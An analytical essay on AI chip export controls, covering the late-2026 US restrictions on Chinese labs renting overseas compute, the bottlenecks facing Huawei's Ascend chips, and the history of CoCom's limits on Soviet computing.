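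Markets reacted quickly to the rule. According to 정, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia told suppliers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Damac, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia compute, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The rent for a B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centres began looking for American tenants. If Americans take over that capacity, the rule increases the leader's compute as well as reducing the rival's.

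### Late models and their causes

On 26 November, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times reported the first signs of an effect on Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. It now hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

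All of this comes from anonymous people familiar with the companies, who may have reasons to exaggerate. A Chinese laboratory can benefit from looking badly hurt if it is seeking state money or domestic chips, or from blaming the US government for a late product if it is seeking investors. Large AI models also run late for reasons unrelated to government restrictions.

Two causes were acting at the same time, but the timing helps to separate them. GLM-5.5 was already going to miss November when the rule took effect, and the week-old rule can hardly have caused that delay. One of Reuters' sources blamed it partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The report therefore contains some evidence that these safeguards slow Chinese developers, but the further slip into 2027 is only a forecast of the effect of losing rented chips under the rule.

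Moonshot and Z.ai are already adapting. Constantin reports that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Safeguards against distillation are therefore less effective at two of these companies than at all four, especially if Google's and Meta's models are nearly as good. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe, where the American rule applies too, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has a data centre with Chinese chips and depends less on rented capacity.

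Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the company has replaced part of the missing compute with a better method. If they don't, GLM-5.4 is a stopgap, and Z.ai's progress depends on the larger model.

A longer interval between Moonshot's releases could mean latency or delay. If K4 is six months late but later models return to the old schedule, the company suffers one setback. If every similar step now takes twelve months instead of six, the company progresses at half its former speed and falls another six months behind each year. Moonshot might also release half as many models but make each one a bigger step, in which case the interval alone would exaggerate the slowdown.

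### Leaky and enforced controls

The Institute for Progress's forecast gives a rough idea of how much access to restricted compute through renting matters. Suppose the leader's compute grows 2.6-fold in 2027, matching the growth in world capacity in Epoch AI's latest count, while algorithms improve threefold and spread freely.

| Renting in 2027 | China's compute at the end of 2027, in H100-equivalents | Growth in the year | Added lag in the year |
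|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as forecast, to 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 1.9-fold | 1.8 months |
| Stays at 1 million | 7.0 million | 1.5-fold | 3.1 months |
| Stops | 6.0 million | 1.3-fold | 4.0 months |

On these assumptions, China would fall further behind even if renting continued, and about twice as fast if all renting ended. Part of the difference is a one-off loss of the chips it already rents. After 2027, if its other sources kept growing at the forecast rate, the lag would lengthen by about 2.6 months a year. The table leaves out any response, such as more smuggling, more legal purchases of H200s or more output from Chinese chipmakers.

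The rule also affects individual companies differently, which national totals don't show. A developer that did four-fifths of its training on rented chips and lost them all would have a fifth of its former compute. Under the formula with fivefold growth in training compute, that adds about seven months of lag. Moonshot may be close to this, while a company with its own large cluster in China may be barely affected.

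This makes the earlier measurements weaker evidence of how well chip controls can work. If chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3, its small lag shows that the controls had a gap. In that case, we can't infer much from it about how Moonshot would do without those chips, or treat K3 as a sign that the controls had reached their limits, as some analysts did in July 2026. The steady lag on Epoch AI's index since 2023 is similarly limited evidence, because in those years smuggling was growing, renting was legal and American models were easier to copy.

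The evidence also does not show that enforced controls would produce a long delay. Chinese companies might use their remaining chips better than the formula assumes, as DeepSeek did with the H800, and enforcement may stay weak. According to 정, the US had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, with 65 a year later if Congress funds them. Officials could also grant many of the new licences.

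Existing rentals can continue without a licence until February 2027, so the first leading Chinese models built entirely under the new conditions will probably not appear before the second half of that year.

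## Do controls speed up a rival's own chip industry?

The harder it is for Chinese companies to smuggle or rent American chips, the more they depend on chips made in China. Critics expect the controls to backfire because Chinese chipmakers will gain customers and money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. The controls have probably sped up some parts of the industry, such as software and packaging. But shortages of equipment and memory have so far kept the industry's output far below what China could have imported.

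### The backfire argument

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that controls do speed up a rival's chip industry. American chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the 2025 restriction on the H20 alone. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on its next chip. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes the same point more generally, that a protected home market helps companies cut costs, fund research and justify bigger factories.

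Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that controls speed up a rival's own chip industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, people in Huang's camp also think that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia had a lot to lose in China, where it held about 66% of the AI chip market in 2024 and Huawei held 23%, according to a Bernstein Research estimate in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

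ITIF's main evidence is Huawei's recovery. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better chip, the 910B. But Huawei still depended on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, that found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some of Huawei's apparent progress therefore came from another gap in the controls.

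ITIF accepts controls on chipmaking equipment and considers them a far better way to slow China than banning chip sales. This concession matters because extra customers can't raise Huawei's output if its suppliers can't get the machines they need to expand.

### China's plans before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 rules. According to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*, a 2014 national plan aimed to make China the world leader in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. ITIF lists state investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47% more than the first) and 344 billion in 2024 (69% more than the second). Funding growth accelerated mildly at most, and the US had already begun restricting Huawei by the time the second fund started.

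However, a government plan doesn't make companies buy local chips. Chinese AI companies mostly kept choosing Nvidia while they could, so the controls may have brought customers to Huawei that Beijing's plans had not.

Huawei's phones show that a company can replace a foreign supplier without getting ahead faster. Before the controls, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, alongside Apple, according to SemiAnalysis. It lost access in late 2020 and did not return to making its own leading phone processor until late 2023, when SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, produced one for the Mate 60 Pro. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites that phone as a case of controls failing to stop Huawei. They did fail to stop it, but Huawei took three years to return, and it did so on an older, less advanced class of process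 than the one it had lost.

### The 2015 block on Intel processors

People often cite an older case as proof that controls backfire. In August 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015, the department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List. It alleged that their Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 machines had been used for "nuclear explosive activities", according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*.

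Sixteen months later, China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors. It reached 93 petaflops (93 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2, the previous record holder.

But the project was already under way. In 2011, the same research centre had built a smaller machine with an earlier processor from the same family. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the block probably didn't affect TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was always going to use the Chinese processor.

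The block delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by at least two years. The machine's owners had planned to double it to a peak of 110 petaflops during 2015 with more Intel parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. In September 2016, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra listed an upgrade with Chinese parts as planned for 2017 (Dongarra, in *International HPC Activities*). Without the block, China might have had two machines of about 100 petaflops in 2016 instead of one.

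TaihuLight was also harder to use than you would expect from its Linpack ranking. Linpack does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, but many scientific programs spend more time fetching data from memory. Another test, HPCG, is designed to resemble those programs.

| June 2016 | Linpack, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
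| Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| K computer (Japan) | 10.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% |

On these HPCG (2016) results, TaihuLight was slower than the machine it had replaced at the top of the list. Its processor could do about 22 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, compared with about seven for Intel's newest Xeon Phi. Existing programs ran poorly because they used only a few of the processor's 260 cores. Dongarra reports that ten people worked to adapt one climate program, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. He still concluded that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". By September 2016 it was running 35 applications, and three of the six finalists for a leading supercomputing prize had used it.

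The block changed China's later supercomputer plans. Dongarra summed up the new attitude as "Anything but from the US" and noted that China's next generation of supercomputers would use no American chips. This is some evidence that controls redirect a rival's later spending, though TaihuLight itself isn't an example.

The TaihuLight case is also a poor guide to AI chips. The supercomputer needed only 40,960 processors, which a country can make on a small production line with a high failure rate, whereas an AI industry needs millions.

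### Three bottlenecks in making AI chips

Lithography is the step that limits how much computing power fits on a chip. A lithography machine shines light through a pattern to print circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength prints very fine lines. China can't buy them, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese version until after 2030. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and can introduce errors with each pass.

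TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) examined a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC had used this method to get close to a 5-nanometre process. But SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors (the switches that make up a chip) into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* quotes a TechInsights analyst who expected "significant yield challenges".

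Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square millimetre, the chance that a piece of silicon with area A has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

so large chips fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield. The same density of defects gives these results for larger pieces, with the last column calculated for a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

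| Processor | Area, in square millimetres | Yield | Working pieces per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% | 321 |
| Half of an Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 51 |
| Half of an Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 14 |
| About the largest possible size | 800 | 12% | 8 |

This shows why Huawei made the 950's processors smaller than the 910C's. Each wafer yields more than three times as many working pieces and about twice as much working silicon in total.

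At those yields, the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 42,000 wafers. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports a projection that SMIC's advanced lines will handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. SMIC has other customers, and its real yields may be much worse, but the supply of processors doesn't seem to be Huawei's tightest constraint.

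The constraint on Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production that year depends heavily on where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
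| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, but Huawei will have to share that memory with other Chinese chip designers.

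### Huawei's output to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so their total computing power would be roughly 25 times that of Huawei's (23 million H100-equivalents versus 880,000).

Without the foreign HBM and the slower memory, Huawei would be much further behind. Epoch AI expresses that gap as the product of two factors.

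| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

As Chinese memory production grows, the main problem becomes the performance of Huawei's chips, so lithography is the bottleneck again. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

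Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total computing power produced. They reached this view shortly after Huawei announced a faster schedule for its next chips. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 reaches 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025, McGuire assumed that Huawei's production that year was 800,000 chips, a deliberately high figure that was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later estimated the same number. Another twofold underestimate would cut the ratio from 25 to about 13, which is still a large gap.

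### Market share and total computing power

Huawei can take most of Nvidia's Chinese sales while China as a whole ends up with less compute. Suppose that without controls a country would import 900 units of compute a year and make 100 itself, and that controls cut its imports to 50.

| | Imports | Made at home | Home companies' share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 900 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
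| Controls, no change in home production | 50 | 100 | 67% | 150 |
| Controls, home production triples | 50 | 300 | 86% | 350 |

Local companies dominate the market in both cases with controls. The middle case is substitution, because local chips take a bigger share without local production rising. Only the last case is acceleration, and the country still has only about a third of the compute it would have had with imports.

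The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. It estimated that the ratio would have been less than four if Washington had allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have had to produce about eight times as much that year to make up for the missing imports.

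The backfire argument is stronger over a longer period. Suppose China's own production starts at an eighth of the total supply it would have had with imports, and the ban speeds up production enough that this fraction grows by half each year. China would catch up after about five years and have more compute from then on. Somebody who expects the next three years of AI to be decisive can accept that outcome, but somebody planning for 2040 might not.

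### What happened to the H200

The Trump administration allowed H200 sales in December 2025 partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, according to McGuire, who opposed the decision. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Four companies splitting those chips could each build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

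Beijing ended up doing more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November and that several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The story also cites a report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors.

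An H200 has about the same arithmetic throughput as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would equal two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. But the 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $20,000 each, that many chips would cost $12 billion, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

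Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, though *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) ran in August under a headline that Chinese chips had already cornered the market. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. Those prices and orders suggest that many buyers would still choose Nvidia if they could.

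This weakens both sides' predictions. More permissive American rules did not win back the market for Nvidia, because Beijing was itself protecting Huawei, and they did not give China the large supply of compute that McGuire feared. Supporters of the backfire argument can reply that years of controls made Beijing distrust American supplies. If so, lifting the controls now can't undo that distrust.

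### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, tested two American policies in December 2026. Under strict enforcement, the US stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, it lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The lags in the table come from the earlier formula, assuming that each year training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold.

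| | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, weak Chinese production | Ratio in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 (up from 6) | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| *Lag under strict enforcement* | *11 months* | *13 months* | *7 months* |
| *Lag under transactional policy* | *9 months* | *7 months* | *5 months* |

If the backfire argument is entirely right about production, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy leads to weak production. The ratio in 2030 is then 5 under either policy, but strict enforcement gives the US a larger advantage in 2027. After 2030, China would be better off under strict enforcement because it would own a large chip industry, while under the transactional policy it would depend on compute that Washington could cut off.

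Strong production may be unlikely, given Epoch AI's forecast, but the two studies measure different things. Rhodium counts all the compute each country can use, while Epoch AI compares two companies' yearly output. Rhodium considers a muddled policy between the two policies most likely, because the US fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

### Telling acceleration from substitution

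Huawei's sales and market share rise whether or not controls speed up China's chip industry, so they can't settle the question. Better evidence would come from comparing China's output of working chips and memory with what it would have produced without controls. Nobody can observe what it would have produced, but differences between parts of the industry give some clues.

Controls probably speed up the development of a rival's chip software. When developers can't get Nvidia chips, they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and their complaints help Huawei find and fix faults. Epoch AI thinks this could make the chips' real performance improve faster than one would expect from their specifications, although it considers the effect small so far. The effect would be easy to see in the share of peak speed that large training runs reach on Ascend chips.

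The controls probably also made advances in packaging more urgent for Huawei, which plans to stack layers of circuits on top of each other to make up for SMIC's less dense processes. It plans to start with phone chips in 2026 and reach Ascend chips in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Nvidia will probably have AI chips with stacked circuits by 2028, so Huawei is still following, partly with imported tools.

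Demand for memory and processors already exceeds what Chinese factories can make. Extra orders can raise prices and pay for new production lines, but output stays low until those lines have equipment and acceptable yields. The November 2026 restrictions could show whether extra demand speeds up this expansion. SemiAnalysis had forecast that CXMT would devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027. If CXMT greatly exceeds that without new supplies of foreign equipment, and its yields hold up, tighter controls will plausibly have sped up the expansion. If it only meets the forecast while Huawei's market share climbs, Chinese chips will mostly be replacing lost imports.

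## How far did CoCom hold back Soviet computing?

Soviet engineers completed their first modern digital computer in 1951, two years after British engineers completed theirs. By the mid-1970s, Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind American ones, and the lag was growing. CoCom, the Western export-control committee, restricted what the Soviet Union could buy for nearly all of that time. This is the longest record of a country being unable to buy computers freely from its rivals, but it is hard to interpret because the Soviet government also made choices that would have left the country behind even without an embargo.

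### Lists, limits and vetoes

CoCom's members agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries, and each government policed its own exporters. A member that wanted to sell a listed item for civilian use could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The US was the strictest member. Wallerstein and Snyder write in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that it restricted many exports that CoCom allowed, and that a law from the early 1950s let it threaten to withdraw aid from uncooperative countries. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that no treaty bound the 17 members, and that only the US controlled the resale of its goods by foreign buyers.

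CoCom began to restrict computers in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025). To decide which ones were too fast, officials later rated each model by its "processing data rate" in millions of bits per second, much as today's rules score chips, according to the historian Mario Daniels's *Safeguarding Détente* (reprinted by DAAD, 2024). In March 1974, a secret American memorandum raised from 8 to 32 the rating at which an export application would face special scrutiny and probable refusal. The BESM-6, the most powerful Soviet computer, had a rating of 13, so American officials were willing to consider allowing sales of machines more than twice as fast as any the Soviet Union made. Slower computers with very large disk memories also got the same scrutiny as fast ones.

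America's allies had less of a lead to protect and wanted the sales. In the late 1960s, the British company ICL negotiated to sell two large computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, which had the world's biggest proton accelerator. The US vetoed the sale in November 1970, and Edward Heath, the British prime minister, appealed to President Nixon. The State Department wanted to allow the sale under supervision, while the Defense Department opposed it. Nixon approved it in May 1971, on condition that Britain enforced safeguards.

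These safeguards became the standard terms for selling large computers to the Soviet Union. Western specialists could enter the computer room to check how the buyer was using the machine, and some lived on site for years. Records of the computer's work went to the local American embassy for intelligence analysts to study. Sellers also limited the buyer's stock of spare parts, because a large computer of the time soon broke down without them. ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year on the safeguards at Serpukhov. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986, but it agreed to these terms because it wanted the computers.

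Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, argues that Washington let Britain export its slower computers mainly to keep it in CoCom, while strictly controlling the faster ones. Daniels objects that Cain overlooks how new the safeguards were. The two accounts are compatible, since Nixon could hardly have made that concession to Britain without some way to supervise the machines.

The allies also argued about China, which for a time faced tighter rules than the Soviet Union. In 1969, CoCom stopped processing licences to export 42 kinds of goods to China, while making it easier to license the same goods for the Soviet Union. Japan, Britain and France wanted to sell to China, and by March 1975 the members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the list. Gong notes that only computers remained.

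The looser period ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter blocked all technology licences for the Soviet Union, and CoCom's members agreed not to propose any more exceptions for it. The Reagan administration then lengthened the lists and put more money and staff into CoCom.

### The dispute over a Cyber 76

In August 1975, the American supercomputer maker Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service in Moscow. The machine had a rating of 723.5, which was 16 times that of the IBM computer the US had approved for a Soviet truck factory and 56 times that of the BESM-6.

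The civilian case for the sale was strong. Moscow was one of three main centres in a United Nations network for sharing weather data, but it had only one BESM-6, which gave it a sixteenth of the computing power of the regional centre in Montréal. American weather officials said Soviet forecasts were consistently worse than their own because the Soviet centre lacked a big enough computer. They also expected better Soviet data to improve American forecasts.

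But the American military used the same model for some of its most sensitive work, including nuclear weapons design. Control Data therefore offered unusually strict safeguards. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, and only they would hold the source code of an operating system written for that one machine. The computer would stop if anyone tried to run it with other software, and a terminal in the United States would monitor it.

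A group of 26 government experts rejected the plan in June 1976. They argued that Soviet users could steal computing time in 100-millisecond pieces, which no safeguard could detect, and that the pieces would add up to a militarily important calculation. Control Data replied that stealing even ten hours a month this way would take 12,000 jobs a day, which would be easy to spot in the records.

Control Data's arithmetic is right, and ten hours is only 1.4% of a month. The company also said that one American nuclear laboratory ran its computer for 350 hours a month. In the Serpukhov case, an expert panel had judged that secretly diverting less than about a quarter of a computer's capacity for two years would not be worth the effort. By 1976, the government wanted near certainty that nobody could divert any time. The Commerce Department refused the licence in June 1977, although neither Control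 Data nor the programme's critics could point to any Soviet breach of earlier agreements.

A 1976 report by a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, warned that people who use a large computer learn how to write software and manage complex systems, and that nobody can take that knowledge back. Control Data answered that selling a computer did not transfer the technology for making one. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, similarly counts the sale of a product as a transfer of technology only if the product reveals how to design, build or use it.

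Romania met the same resistance. It made printers and disk drives with Control Data, hoping to eventually buy a supercomputer for oil exploration, but Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021) reports that no American department would support the sale.

### Soviet and Western machines compared

The Soviet lag was short at first and grew at most later steps. Most of the dates in this table come from Goodman and the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The dates for Elbrus and personal computers are approximate.

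| Step | West | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that stores its own program | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, 1964 | 6 years |
| Integrated circuits in a sizeable computer | RCA Spectra 70, 1965 | 1972–73 | 7 years |
| Family of compatible computers | IBM 360, 1965 | First ES models, 1972–74 | 7–9 years |
| Main memory made of chips | IBM 370, 1971 | Later ES models, expected in late 1980 | 9 years |
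| About 12 million operations per second | Control Data 7600, 1969 | Elbrus-1, about 1980 | 11 years |
| IBM-type personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | ES-1840, 1986 | 5 years |

The Soviet lag in mainstream computers stayed at around six or seven years from the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, then began to grow. In 1980, the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would still be using general-purpose computers in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of 15 years or more. The lag was shorter for personal computers, which were also easier to buy. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) notes that the Soviet Union could legally import personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea even before CoCom lifted controls on most personal computers in 1990.

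The BESM-6 shows how a lag grows when a country keeps building the same machine. When production began in 1965, its processor was about as fast as that of the Control Data 3600, released two years earlier. The Soviet Union kept making the BESM-6 until 1977. Until 1973, no other computer in serial production there had even a tenth of its processing power, and by then the two-year lag had grown to ten years.

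Speed ratings exaggerate some of these gaps and understate others. The Cyber 76 was officially rated 56 times as fast as the BESM-6, but Americans estimated that it was only about 16 times as fast at weather forecasting. The BESM-6, however, often did less work than its processor speed suggested, because its memory was small and slow and its equipment for storing and printing data was unreliable. In the 1970s, Time magazine compared the fastest ES design, which could perform 1.5 million operations per second, with the Cyber 76, which could perform up to 12 million.

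The Soviet Union was further behind in the number of computers than in the quality of its best ones. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories built 800 computers in 1970 and American companies built 16,000. The United States had about 63,000 computers in use and the Soviet Union had 5,000 to 6,000, although Goodman thought one of the sources behind such estimates put the Soviet number much too low. On these figures, the US had about 11 times as many computers and was building 20 times as many each year, so the gap was widening.

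Individual models show the same imbalance. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 M-20s and M-220s in about 15 years, and only a little over 150 BESM-6s in twelve. By official rating, a single Cyber 76 would have equalled more than a third of all the BESM-6s built, combined.

Soviet computer production had grown by about 32% a year since 1960, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). At that rate, the Soviet Union would not have matched the number of computers American companies built in 1970 until about 1981.

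### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

By the 1960s, Soviet planners wanted computers for keeping records and managing factories as well as for scientific calculations. They needed a family of compatible machines, so that an organisation could move to a bigger model without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and poorly suited to office work, and factories probably made fewer than 1,000 of them. IBM's 360 family already met these needs. IBM had built more than 35,000 360 machines by 1970, and a huge amount of software existed for them.

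The Soviet Union and its allies therefore based their Unified System, called ES or Ryad, on IBM's System/360. N. C. Davis and Goodman called it "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's machines in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978). Copying a proven design reduced the risk of another failure. East Germany, which was already making an IBM-type computer, also argued for this approach.

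Sources disagree about when the Soviet Union made the decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, published by RAND, writes that a senior Soviet official revealed it around 1964, while the official history gives December 1969. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, emphasises a 1967 government resolution that made foreign computers part of the plan for expanding Soviet production. These may be different stages of one decision, from an early plan to an agreement with the allies.

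Copying meant that Soviet computers would lag behind IBM's even if everything went to plan. The Soviet Union waited to see whether the IBM 360 would succeed, then had to study it, adapt it to Soviet parts and set up production. IBM announced the 360 in 1964. The Soviet government announced its copy, the ES, in December 1967, and the first models went into production in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement. By then IBM had already replaced the 360 with the 370.

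The lag grew because each generation took longer to copy, as it needed more advanced chips and more complicated software. The ES programme was already at least three years late in 1973. The Soviet Union also couldn't easily switch to another design after spending so much on factories, training and programs for the IBM one. The CIA expected it to need about seven years to recover its investment, and expected the existing ES models to remain dominant during that time.

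Western experts judged that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, although copying the software was supposed to save the most time. The lowest layer of IBM's code was almost useless on the ES machines because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

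Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister responsible for the industry, later said of the decision to copy Western computers that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello agrees that the decision crippled Soviet computer research and made it dependent on the West. But the Soviet Union was already about six years behind with its own designs, and those designs had served ordinary users badly. According to Goodman, earlier card readers jammed so often that they were effectively unusable half the time. The copied machines, the ES series, were the first Soviet computers to offer customers even a little convenience. Copying probably gave Soviet offices better computers in the 1970s than they would otherwise have had, but made it much harder for Soviet engineers to catch up.

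### What acquired machines contributed

The Soviet Union obtained Western computers through legal purchases, resale by third countries, front companies and spies. The National Academies reports that the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 requests for documents and hardware between 1976 and 1980, and that about 70% of what it obtained was subject to export controls.

According to the CIA, IBM's technical documents were more useful for developing the ES series than IBM's computers were. Much of this information was openly available. The Soviet Union legally owned some IBM systems and could take part in SHARE, a group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. Soviet engineers could learn what a circuit did by examining a machine, but they often couldn't make the circuit. When Soviet factories tried to copy a series of Texas Instruments chips exactly, production problems forced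 them to change the design.

The persistent Soviet lag weakens Bucy's case against selling finished computers. If a few machines had been enough to teach the Soviet Union how to build its own, its long experience with Western computers should have reduced the lag. But Bucy also argued that manufacturing knowledge mattered most, and the Soviet experience supports that argument.

An acquired machine helped most when it removed a specific bottleneck. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally supplied milling machines and their controls, which the Soviet Union used to make quieter submarine propellers. A factory can keep using a milling machine without knowing how to build one. A computer can also serve its owner for years, but it helps others only if they can use it, learn from it or make more.

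Computers spread slowly within the Soviet Union because organisations competed for them. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries sent requests for identical machines through several intelligence agencies and outbid one another. This wasted money and left no one in charge of putting the computers where they were most useful.

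Soviet manufacturers offered little service, so each computer centre repaired and altered its own machines. After enough alterations, two centres with the same model could no longer share programs. The government also restricted foreign travel, which stopped specialists from learning directly from Western colleagues, and other political restrictions slowed the spread of what they did learn.

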